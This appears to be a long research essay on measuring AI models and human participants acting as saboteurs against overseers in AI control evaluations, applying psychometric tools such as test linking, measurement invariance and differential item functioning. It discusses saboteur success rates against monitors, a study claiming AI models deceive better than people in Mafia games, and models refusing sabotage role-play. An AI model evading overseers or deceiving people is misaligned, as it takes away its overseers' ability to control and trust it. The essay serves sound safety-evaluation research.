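In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents replied that statistical links among existing tests could provide the same information. Congress asked the National Research Council whether one scale could connect state and commercial tests with each other and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of what American students know.

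The resulting report, *Uncommon Measures* (1999), concluded that it was not feasible to put all these tests on a single scale or to report individual students' results on the NAEP scale. Including fewer tests would not help much unless they were very similar. The tests differed in content, format and margin of error, in how schools used them, and in what depended on the results. The committee also warned that a formula linking two tests is often easy to calculate even when it is misleading. For example, one could link a reading test to a mathematics test, but the converted scores would have no clear meaning.

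Earlier studies had linked tests with mixed results. In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight reading tests at a cost of about $1 million, with 200,000 students in one phase alone. The links were reasonably accurate and were similar for boys and girls, but they differed between racial groups. The results were obsolete by the time they came out, mainly because the tests had changed. A later study of four states found that linking to NAEP gave an individual student's score a 95 percent interval almost two standard deviations wide.

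The study most relevant to saboteurs involved 8,239 applicants to the US military, who took the armed forces' aptitude test and a NAEP survey. The researchers told them that nothing depended on the survey. The resulting link was accurate to about 0.02 standard deviations, but its meaning was in doubt because the applicants may not have tried very hard on the survey. A link between human and AI saboteurs could have the same problem, however precise it was, if the people did their best and a model held back, or the reverse.

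Demand for linking continued after the refusal. *Uncommon Measures Revisited* (Dorans, 2020) restated the committee's conclusions in response to the linking studies that had appeared since.

### Links among AI benchmarks

Linking is easier when the test takers are AI models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, rated more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks. Fitting an item response model to thousands of questions at once would have taken too much computing, so they fitted subsets of at least 100 questions separately. The resulting scales had different zero points and units.

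But every model had answered every question, so the models could serve as anchors. Li and colleagues used a linear link like the one above to put all the subsets on one scale. This method, called common-person calibration, is a larger version of the one-group design than any school could run.

Once the questions have known difficulties, a new model needs to answer only a few of them. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, Li and colleagues got close to the full result with 41 of the 5,600 questions. But 41 human runs at two hours each would still take 82 hours. The difficulties also have to be estimated first, and Zheng and Yang cite a 2026 finding that standard ways of fitting item response models can be unreliable when few models take part. A pool of 20 people would presumably have the same problem.

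Even with unlimited time, common-person calibration could only improve the human and AI scales separately, because joining them this way would require a participant who belongs to both pools.

### Individuals and averages

People who want a single scale can reply that testers wrote these standards for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2018) make this argument about *Uncommon Measures* in *Validation methods for aggregate-level test scale linking*. They wanted to compare average scores across US school districts for research, not to score individual students.

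Each state had its own test, but a representative sample of students in every state also took NAEP. Reardon and colleagues calculated how far each district was above or below its state's average on the state test, in standard deviations. They used the state's mean and standard deviation on NAEP to convert that into a NAEP score, adjusting for reliability. A few large urban districts had their own NAEP averages, so the researchers could check the converted scores against them. They judged the link accurate enough for studying national patterns, but not for fine distinctions between districts in different states. Bolt (2021), in *Commentary on Reardon, Kalogrides, and Ho*, found preliminary support for using it in research. Moses and Neil Dorans were less convinced, because they found that links between districts' average scores on two tests varied from state to state, even when the averages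 correlated at 0.98 or higher.

Fisher (2001), in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, criticizes the standards themselves. He argues that shoppers don't expect the weight of apples to depend on the brand of scale, and that testers should likewise demand that measured ability not depend on the test. He regards equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement. If a measure works the same way in two supposedly different populations, he treats them as samples of one population for that measure. By that reasoning, people and AI models would belong on one scale whenever shared overseers kept the same relative difficulty for both. I think the reasoning is sound, but it makes the single scale depend on a result that nobody has yet obtained.

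The argument from averages supports using a single scale to chart when typical models overtook typical skilled people, because an error of 100 points might shift the date without changing the trend. It gives less support to using the scale to decide whether to deploy a particular model. That is a high-stakes decision about an individual, and the same error could mean that the real success rate is about 16 percent when the expected rate is 10 percent.

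## The case for keeping human and AI results apart

A laboratory deciding about one model could skip the conversion and report what that model did. Some researchers go further and argue that a test score is meaningful only for the kind of test taker the test was made for. They were writing about examinations, personality tests and AI benchmarks, so applying their arguments to saboteurs is an inference. If the arguments do apply, they count against even a limited link between human and AI results, as well as a single scale.

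### Tests made for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call on researchers to stop giving AI models tests designed for people and develop tests for AI instead. They compare this practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it was dead.

The designers of a psychological test start from a theory of some human trait, write questions that should reflect it, and try them on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. They keep the questions whose answers fit the theory. An AI model doesn't belong to that population, so its answers may depend on the trait in a different way, or the trait may not exist in it. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat the model's score as a measurement of the human trait without checking.

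The condition to check is measurement invariance. If *X* is the result, ξ the underlying ability and *g* the group, the distribution of results *F* must satisfy

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y).$$

For one scale to compare two groups fairly, knowing someone's group should not improve our prediction of their result once we know their ability. A person and a model with equal covert capability must therefore have the same chance of success against every overseer. If this condition fails, Sühr and colleagues conclude that either the test is flawed or the ability is a different thing in the two groups. In their example, open-mindedness explained about 36 percent of the variation in people's answers to one personality question, but only about 6 percent of the variation across 100 runs of GPT-4.

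Similar averages can't replace this check. A model that always picks the same option on a personality test scores near the middle of the scale because some of the questions are worded in reverse, and people tend to score near the middle too. Similarly, a person and a model that both succeed in 30 percent of control evaluations could have done so with quite different abilities.

Other papers have reached similar conclusions about using human tests on language models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) warns against using tests of sexism, racism and morality this way, based on a trial with 17 models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) offers a questionnaire written for language models.

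Control evaluations are unusual because they were designed for AI models, so the human participants are the ones taking a test made for someone else. But Sühr and colleagues doubt that even an AI benchmark measures the same thing in every model. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average gives law nearly six times the weight for no good reason. They also leave open whether a model is more like an individual or a population. A hundred runs of one model could correspond to a hundred attempts by one person or to one attempt each by a hundred people, and the margin of error depends on which comparison is right.

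Those who would keep human and AI results apart still accept that benchmarks can rank models trained on the same data, and that comparing models with people can be informative. They object to carrying a human-AI comparison from one task to another, because the relationship may not hold on the second task, and an offset between human and AI ratings is useful only if it does.

### What a score assumes

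Comparing two groups requires first choosing what to calculate. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position* (a separate paper despite the shared title), argue that every AI evaluation assumes a theory of capability, usually without stating it. Most evaluators report average accuracy, which treats all questions as equally informative and errors as random noise. An item response model instead treats ability as a hidden quantity that generates the answers, and lets questions differ in difficulty and slope.

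The number of successes and the ability estimate can rank the same two saboteurs in opposite orders. In an invented example, each saboteur has one run against each of twelve overseers of known difficulty, six with a slope of 1 and six with a slope of 2. Saboteur A gets past all six overseers with a slope of 1 and none of the others. Saboteur B gets past one overseer with a slope of 1 and four with a slope of 2. A has more successes, 6 to 5. But the ability estimate depends on successes weighted by slope, which total 6 for A and 1 + (4 × 2) = 9 for B, so B gets the higher rating.

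How often the two rankings differ depends on the test. When Li and colleagues ranked more than 3,000 models by ability instead of accuracy, 23 to 31 percent of them moved by more than ten places, though ten places is not far in a list that long. Jo and Wilson found mostly the same order under both methods in a trial with seven models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two rankings differ more when the slopes vary more. If all the slopes are equal and everyone faces the same overseers equally often, the two rankings must be the same.

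For a safety decision, A's extra success may matter more than B's higher rating. An overseer's slope measures how well it tells saboteurs apart, but not how often a deployed model would face that overseer or how much damage a success would do.

Jo and Wilson describe other theories that might suit saboteurs better. In one, a test taker either has or lacks each of several skills, and must have every skill a question requires to answer it. Covert capability fits this theory because a saboteur must both reach the goal and avoid being noticed. They also point out that these theories were developed for people, whose mistakes we can often treat as random. An AI model's results shift systematically with the wording of the task, the model's settings and the surrounding context. An AI rating therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings, whereas a human rating applies to a person,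 who has no such settings.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, adds that all the parameters of an item response model may change if the subjects or items used to estimate them change. Rasch's finding that the choice of questions doesn't matter holds only if the formula is true of everyone in the pool, and adding AI models to a pool of people may make it false. Suppose an overseer's difficulty is 100 points for people and 300 for models. In a pool that is half people, the fitted difficulty would be around 200. In a pool with nine models for every person, it would be closer to 280, and the people's ratings would change even though their results hadn't.

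Hernández-Orallo's solution is to calculate difficulty from the task. For puzzles that ask for the next terms of a sequence, the difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest hint that lets a reference model solve the puzzle, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs. Across 51 puzzles and 12 other models, this measure correlated with success at −0.79. It's hard to see what the equivalent would be for an overseer, because an overseer's strictness depends on what it happens to notice.

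### Equal ratings, unequal risks

Someone choosing safeguards needs to know how likely a particular saboteur is to get past a given overseer on a given kind of task. Suppose two saboteurs face the same overseer equally often on programming tasks and office tasks. Both succeed half the time overall, but one succeeds on 50 percent of each kind of task, while the other succeeds on 95 percent of programming tasks and 5 percent of office tasks.

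The uneven saboteur's odds are 19 to 1 on programming, which is 512 Elo points above even odds, and 1 to 19 on office work, which is 512 points below. Its average is therefore zero, the same as the steady saboteur's. If we set the tasks' average difficulty to zero, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) does for AI models and questions, both saboteurs are rated 0. The last column shows what the fitted ratings would predict for either saboteur.

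| Success rate | Steady | Uneven | Predicted for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50% | 95% | 72.5% |
| Office work | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average with an overseer 200 points stricter | 24% | 44% | 28% |

The ratings match the average success rate exactly but miss every individual rate by 22.5 percentage points. If the model under review will only write code, the steady saboteur will succeed half the time and the uneven one almost always. Even on an equal mix of tasks, with one independent attempt at each kind, the steady saboteur has a 75 percent chance of at least one success and the uneven one has a 95 percent chance. Making the overseer stricter also helps much less against the uneven saboteur, because most of its successes come from tasks on which it has a large margin.

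The numbers are extreme, but uneven performance is normal. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the observation that models differ systematically in which questions they do relatively well on, and adds a term for this to the usual item response formula.

### What to report instead

The simplest alternative is a table of success rates, with the saboteur, the overseer, the kind of task and the number of runs listed for each. The table can include a saboteur who never succeeds, who would have no finite rating. If a model fails in all 100 runs, its true success rate is probably below about 3 percent, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent interval.

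Jo and Wilson would have evaluators fill in an Evaluation Card stating what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. The evaluators would also check whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory of capability.

A profile reports several abilities separately. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete can clear two meters is more useful than knowing that the athlete cleared 85 percent of all attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was. They graded benchmark questions from 0 to 5 for how much each demands of 18 capabilities, such as working memory, and used the results to profile six AI systems. They also asked 410 employees which capabilities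 their work requires. The systems' profiles varied more between capabilities than between model families. A saboteur's profile might at least give separate figures for reaching the goal and for staying unnoticed, on each kind of task.

Profiles also depend on assumptions. Jo and Wilson estimated markedly higher social reasoning in some models from the same answers when they treated world knowledge as a separate skill, because lack of knowledge could then explain some of the failures.

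The third option is to report the worst case, the highest success rate in any condition. In the example, this is 50 percent for the steady saboteur and 95 percent for the uneven one. Reporting the worst case suits a cautious decision, but the highest of many noisy estimates usually overstates the true rate. If a saboteur's true rate is 10 percent in each of 30 conditions, with 20 runs in each, the highest observed rate is typically about 25 percent. Testers can correct for this by repeating the worst condition with fresh runs.

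### Comparing without a scale

Supporters of a shared scale can reply that these tables also compare people and models. If people get past an overseer in 40 percent of runs and a model does so in 60 percent, the model did better under those conditions, whether or not invariance holds. Prunty and colleagues want human and AI profiles placed in the same space, with both groups' abilities graded against the same demands. People and models can take the same tests even if their results are reported separately.

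Some specialists also think that requiring invariance is too strict. Robitzsch (2023), in *To Check or Not to Check?*, calls it neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. If six questions about self-image work differently for men and women, using only some of them would show a different gap between the sexes. Robitzsch accepts this as long as the conclusion is only about those six questions. He adds that dropping the questions that work differently can change what the test measures. Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, likewise considers invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for descriptive comparisons of groups. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, defend the requirement against an earlier critique, which they consider conceptually and statistically mistaken.

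Robitzsch's argument supports a table of success rates for a fixed set of overseers, but not an offset meant for other overseers. Comparing individuals is even harder, which Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows for scores that count correct answers. A score is partly luck, so the best estimate of a saboteur's true level lies between their score and their group's average. Suppose a person and a model both score 60 percent, people average 40 percent, models average 80 percent, and the reliability is 0.8 for both. The best estimates are then 56 percent for the person and 64 percent for the model, a gap that shrinks with more runs.

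More seriously, a table has no figure for a combination of overseer and task that nobody has run. Five overseers and six kinds of task make 30 combinations. At 100 runs each and two hours per run, filling in the human half would take 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person. If ratings are additive, ten numbers describe all 30 combinations for one saboteur, and most of those numbers carry over to the next saboteur. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reuses fitted numbers in this way for AI models and questions. It holds the questions' difficulties and slopes fixed and finds the ability that best explains a new model's answers. The formula then gives that model's chance of correctly answering questions it hasn't been given.

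Laboratories will keep changing their overseers, so some results will always be missing. A reader who fills a gap with the rate for the most similar overseer is assuming that the two overseers are equally strict. A rating formula also relies on an assumption, but the assumption is explicit, and a laboratory can test it by hiding some known results and predicting them from the rest.

The two imaginary saboteurs show how badly that can fail. If the uneven saboteur's programming results are hidden, the formula predicts a 5 percent success rate at programming, when the true rate is 95 percent. It makes this error because the steady saboteur did equally well on both kinds of task, so it treats the two kinds as equally hard.

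## Whether the test measures the same thing in people and in models

A strict overseer doesn't make a comparison unfair if it is equally strict with people and AI models of the same overall ability. An overseer that is stricter with one group shows differential item functioning, or DIF. Raw results can't reveal DIF. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF, points out that two groups can have significantly different total scores even when no question is biased, since one group may have more of the ability. To find DIF, testers have to compare people and models who do equally well on the rest of the test. Sühr and colleagues require invariance for any comparison between groups, which here would mean that no overseer shows DIF.

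### How testers look for DIF

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski et al., 2026) applies two standard methods to students and chatbots. Both methods first match the groups on ability. To examine one question, the researchers counted each test taker's correct answers on all the other questions, then compared students and chatbots with similar counts. They left out the question being examined because any bias in it would distort the matching. For saboteurs, the count would be successes against all overseers except the one being examined.

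The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts everyone into bands by count. In band *k*, let $a_k$ people succeed and $b_k$ fail, let $c_k$ models succeed and $d_k$ fail, and let $n_k$ be the total. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k}$$

is the people's odds of success divided by those of equally able models. A value of 1 means no DIF. Zeinfeld and colleagues follow guidelines from the testing company ETS, which treat a ratio below 1.5 in either direction as negligible and a ratio of 2 or more as large. In Elo points, those limits are about 70 and 120.

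The other method is a logistic regression,

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 R G,$$

where *R* is the count of other successes and *G* is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. If only β₂ differs from zero, the overseer is easier or harder for models by the same amount at every level of ability. If β₃ also differs from zero, the gap changes with ability and can even reverse, so that an overseer favors models among weak saboteurs and people among strong ones.

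A biased overseer also distorts the DIF estimates for the fair ones, because it is included in the matching. Suppose people and models are equally capable and four of five overseers treat them alike, but the fifth is 500 points harder for models. Averaged over all five, the models seem to be 100 points behind. Relative to that average, each fair overseer looks 100 points easier for models, and the biased one looks only 400 points harder. Testers therefore purify the anchors by dropping the overseer with the largest DIF, matching the groups again on the remaining four, and repeating until the set of anchors stops changing. In this example, one round gives the fair overseers a DIF of zero and the biased one a DIF of 500.

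Purification assumes that most of the anchors are fair. If all five overseers were 100 points harder for models than for people, none would show DIF, and the offset would come out 100 points too low. The results would look the same if the models were actually less capable.

The tests also need a lot of data. When both groups succeed in about half their runs, the tests need about 130 runs from each group against each overseer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 120-point DIF. At two hours a run, the human runs take about 260 hours per overseer.

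### Two overseers, opposite gaps

In this invented example, each group has 100 runs against each of two overseers.

| Overseer | People succeed | Models succeed | Models' lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | +141 |
| B | 60% | 40% | −141 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average offset of zero describes neither overseer. Using it to predict the models' results from the people's gives 40 percent against A and 60 percent against B, and both predictions are off by 20 percentage points. Sampling error doesn't explain this, because the two gaps differ by 282 rating points, with a 95 percent interval from 143 to 421.

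It is tempting to ask which overseer is the unfair one, but these results can't answer that. Let Δ be the true difference in capability, and let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the advantage that each overseer gives to models. Then

$$\Delta + d_A = 141, \qquad \Delta + d_B = -141.$$

The two equations have three unknowns, so they determine only the difference between $d_A$ and $d_B$. The models may be exactly as capable as the people, with A too easy on them and B too hard. They may also be 141 points better, with A fair and B 282 points too hard on them.

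More overseers would help. If three others show leads of 130, 145 and 148 points for the models, B is the outlier, and purification leaves an offset of 141 points. But this is a majority vote, and if the four overseers that agree are all built on the same AI model, they may agree because they share a weakness.

B may also be the overseer the laboratory plans to use. If so, dropping it would make the ratings more consistent but worse at predicting how saboteurs would do against that overseer. Zeinfeld and colleagues caution that DIF can come from a second real ability rather than a fault in the question. This suggests that an overseer that models find unusually hard may be testing a real ability that they are bad at.

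### People and chatbots on the same exams

Few studies have directly tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between people and AI models, and Zeinfeld and colleagues believe theirs is the first. They used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 test takers. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times. The researchers left out people whose ability was in a range no chatbot reached.

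The logistic method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 exam questions, some for favoring the chatbots and others for favoring the students. These differences barely show in the chemistry test averages, which were about 71 percent correct for students and 76 percent for chatbots. On a question about tracking a solution's concentration through several steps, 43 percent of students and 92 percent of chatbots were right. On a question about interpreting a diagram, 92 percent of students and 48 percent of chatbots were right. Before any matching, the chatbots are therefore about 470 rating points ahead on the first question and 430 behind on the second. The two invented overseers show the same pattern at a third of the size.

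The researchers checked how often the methods raise false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random samples of students and rerunning the analysis 50 times for each test. The logistic method flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three questions that barely correlated with the rest of the test, one of which was among the original ten. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which had flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 exam questions in the real comparison, raised many more false alarms.

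On all 20 questions that both methods flagged, the published Mantel-Haenszel and logistic results show opposite groups having the advantage. A label in the Mantel-Haenszel results appears to be reversed, because the raw chemistry scores match the logistic results every time.

Two chemistry experts then examined the flagged questions on the chemistry test. The chatbots did well where a formal rule gives the answer, and avoided some common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt is composed of atoms rather than ions. They did worse on incomplete diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. These results come from a chemistry test, so it is only an inference that human and AI saboteurs would differ as much when trying to evade an overseer. The sample of chatbots was also narrow, because twenty runs of one chatbot are not equivalent to twenty students. Zeinfeld and colleagues also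 note that the newer models may have been trained on some of the questions.

Other researchers have fitted people and AI models on a single scale, but doing so does not check for DIF. In *AUDITA*, Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026) used an item response model to rate trivia enthusiasts and 18 AI models on questions about audio clips. The people rated two and a half to three units of ability higher. In the multiple-choice version, people averaged 60 percent and the models about 16 percent. Random guessing would have scored 25 percent, because each question had four options. Some of the models were probably failing to give usable answers, in which case part of the gap is due to the format rather than to understanding audio.

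*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) still leaves the joint calibration of people and models to future work, and lists differential item functioning (DIF) and dependence among related models as things to check first.

Consistent results from a model don't show that a test works the same way for models as for people. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, fitted a scale to 6,245 Korean adults' answers to 14 questions about their digital skills. An AI model then answered as 1,300 invented people with matching demographics. Its answers were highly consistent (a reliability coefficient of about 0.94). But the adults chose the lowest option in 14 to 22 percent of answers, and the AI did so in 0.2 to 0.3 percent. On 12 of the 14 questions, the AI's answers were also more predictable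 than the fitted scale implies. The survey measured self-reported skill rather than ability. Still, getting the same rating for an AI each time a control evaluation is repeated wouldn't show that the rating means what it means for a person.

DIF can be large even when the test takers are the same. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 AI models the same questions in several languages. To correct for some languages being harder overall, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages as anchors. They then tested the remaining questions for DIF against the English versions.

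| Benchmark | Questions with significant DIF | Average shift | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 48.3% | 1.14 log-odds | 198 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 31.8% | 1.50 log-odds | 261 |

Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. The shares varied by language, reaching 69 percent for Swahili on Global MMLU. The study compares languages, not people and models, so it doesn't measure how large differential item functioning (DIF) would be between human and AI saboteurs. It shows that individual questions can still be off by hundreds of points after correcting for an overall offset.

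People and models can also agree on the order of difficulty but disagree on the spacing. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found this with ratings of online comments, where a scale fitted only to AI models kept the human order but diverged from the human scale at the severe end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something similar for ability, using 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models, as Romero and colleagues argued in support of a common scale. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time adds almost no difficulty for models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Converting the human scale to the model scale with a single offset and stretch would misplace tasks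 in the 2-to-30-minute range.

### One detector, two kinds of deceiver

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared human and AI deceivers by having one AI detector read what both said. The deception took place in games of Mafia, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the rest are bystanders. Each day, everyone talks and then votes to eliminate one player, and each night the mafia eliminate a bystander. The mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players, and the bystanders win if they vote out all the mafia.

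Kao and colleagues ran 35 games, each with ten GPT-4o agents, two of them mafia. They compared these with 28 human games from an earlier dataset. The detector, GPT-4 Turbo, read each game's daytime conversation up to a given day, with any revealed roles removed, and named two suspects. The table shows how often it named at least one of the two mafia members, with the number of transcripts in brackets.

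| Transcript up to | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.43% (35) | 46.43% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51.43% (35) | 57.14% (28) |
| Day 3 | 68.75% (32) | 73.91% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78.00% (9) | 62.50% (8) |
| All transcripts | 52.27% (111) | 58.62% (87) |
| Chance | 37.77% | 40.29% |

It named both members in 8.09 percent of AI transcripts and 12.64 percent of human ones, compared with chance rates of 2.20 and 2.64 percent, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that AI models are better than people at deceiving in conversation.

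The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The overall gap is 6.35 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin would be about 14 points either way even if every transcript were independent. They aren't, because the same 63 games appear up to four times each. If we count a mafia pair as caught when the detector names at least one of them, the AI players lead by about 45 Elo points, with an interval from −54 to 143. Some of that lead comes from game size, because the human games averaged 9.46 players, which makes guessing a little easier. The detector beat chance by 14.5 percentage points on AI games and 18.3 on human ones, so the gap above chance is under 4 points.

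Kao and colleagues write that the result holds regardless of the day, but it reversed on day four, when the detector was right on 7 of 9 AI transcripts and 5 of 8 human ones. Those samples are far too small to show that people had become better deceivers than the AIs. On day one, the detector scored below chance on AI games, so it had apparently found nothing useful in them by then.

A bigger sample wouldn't remove the difference between the AI and human transcripts. AI messages averaged 110 words and human messages 6, and the AI players sent nearly four times as many. That comes to roughly 30,000 words per AI game and 430 per human game. The detector's accuracy rose as it read more days, so Kao and colleagues rejected the idea that the long transcripts had overwhelmed it. But later days also bring votes and eliminations, which are informative however long the messages are. Only running AI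 games with six-word messages would show whether the detector does better or worse on them. In the terms used for saboteurs, the detector is a single anchor that may have differential item functioning (DIF) of unknown size and direction.

The bystanders also differed: AI mafia played among AI bystanders and human mafia among human ones, so the detector's accuracy depended on how suspicious the bystanders looked. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) took more care over this in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, which studies 150 games between AI models of Werewolf, a version of the same game. They compared ordinary wolves only with ordinary villagers, and adjusted for message length and each model's style. Even so, one of the clearest differences, wolves' more emotional language, depended almost entirely on a single Chinese word for "too". Because the games had no human players, the researchers don't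 attribute any of the differences to AI specifically.

The people in the Mafia study were crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Kao and colleagues discarded 16 of the original 44 games because of technical problems or because people weren't voting. The players in the remaining games may have been trying hard, but nothing shows that they were good at Mafia.

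The study also measured only how well the mafia stayed unnoticed, not how often they won, although covert capability requires both. The results support only the claim that one old detector was slightly less accurate on these AI games than on these human ones.

A better design would give people and models the same message limits, put both in the same games, and use several detectors. Kao and colleagues mention one earlier study in which people and models played together, but its players had to speak in turns, which may have helped the models.

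### Time allowed and length of task

The time limit can decide whether people or AI agents score higher. In 2024, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that it gave to human experts and AI agents. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The offset between human and AI scores on these tasks could therefore have been positive, close to zero or negative, depending on the time limit.

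That crossover at about eight hours is probably out of date because it comes from 2024 models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have kept improving quickly at the kinds of work involved in AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. We can't infer from longer time horizons where a new crossover would be, if there is one, because a time horizon describes how long a task takes people, not how long anyone is allowed to spend on it.

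People still do better than models at some work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hidden goals may vary in the same way, though this is an inference. If they do, a model could do better than people on goals with a clear test of success and worse on goals that take judgment.

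Whether people or models are more reliable can also depend on the length of the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates the task length at which people's success curve crosses a model's, with the model more reliable on shorter tasks and people more reliable on longer ones. This crossover length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period.

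But when two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either one can greatly shift the point where they cross. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion of the same analysis, has a headline figure equal to more than 800,000 years. The crossover for Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. For saboteurs, it would be safer to report the offset at a few stated task lengths.

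Measured human times are also scarce for the longest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) noted in March that METR often had to estimate them. The time horizon of Opus 4.6 was then about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 specialist hours and easily cost over a million dollars.

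### Tools, pay and repeated attempts

Under the standard guidance in educational testing, evidence for a test must be relevant to the people and the use the test is meant for. The participants in a human baseline must therefore suit the claim. A laboratory claiming that a model is more capable than skilled professionals can't rely on crowd workers. It would also have to publish the resources its participants had, because several ordinary choices about them can change the result a good deal.

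What a human baseline measures depends partly on whether people may use AI tools. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A baseline of people with AI assistants therefore partly measures the assistants, and it goes out of date when better ones appear. A baseline of people without them is more stable, but may describe a kind of saboteur that hardly exists any more.

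Effort is harder to control. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise for METR's original work on time horizons. METR paid them extra for speed or success, and some failed because they gave up, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of that work. METR has given little weight to its participants' success rates because it thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If a human saboteur quits after an hour because the pay isn't worth it, their failure is weak evidence about their skill.

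ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much the human baseline affects METR's results. METR uses the average time of successful human attempts as a task's length. Accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling rate changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This suggests that a poor human baseline would distort the offset for saboteurs much more than the trend in AI ratings.

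Practice could give people an advantage over a model that has no memory of its earlier runs, because a person who has faced an overseer ten times has learned something about it. A laboratory could avoid this by using a new person for each run, or by giving the model notes from its earlier runs.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a person and a model each succeed in 10 percent of runs. If the person gets one attempt and the model gets the best of five, the model's success rate rises to 41 percent, which would rate it about 320 Elo points above the person even though they are equally capable.

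In a control evaluation, though, getting caught could end the exercise. Suppose that in each attempt the saboteur succeeds 10 percent of the time and gets caught 30 percent of the time, and that otherwise nothing happens and it may try again. With five attempts, its chance of success is 23 percent instead of 41. Even with unlimited attempts, it is only

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.30} = 25\%.$$

A rule on attempts therefore has to say what happens after a failure, and it has to be the same for people and models.

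### Models that refuse the part

A model may also refuse to play the saboteur. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which about 30 percent of major language models' responses to standard human personality scales were refusals. Refusal rates for sabotage could be much higher or lower, depending on the model and the prompt.

Counting refusals as failures makes a model look weaker. Suppose people succeed in 40 of 100 runs, and a model refuses 30 of its 100 runs and succeeds in 42 of the other 70. Its success rate is 60 percent if refusals are excluded and 42 percent if they count as failures, which puts its rating 141 or 14 points above people's, respectively. A new prompt that ended the refusals could therefore add 127 points to the model's rating without making it any more capable.

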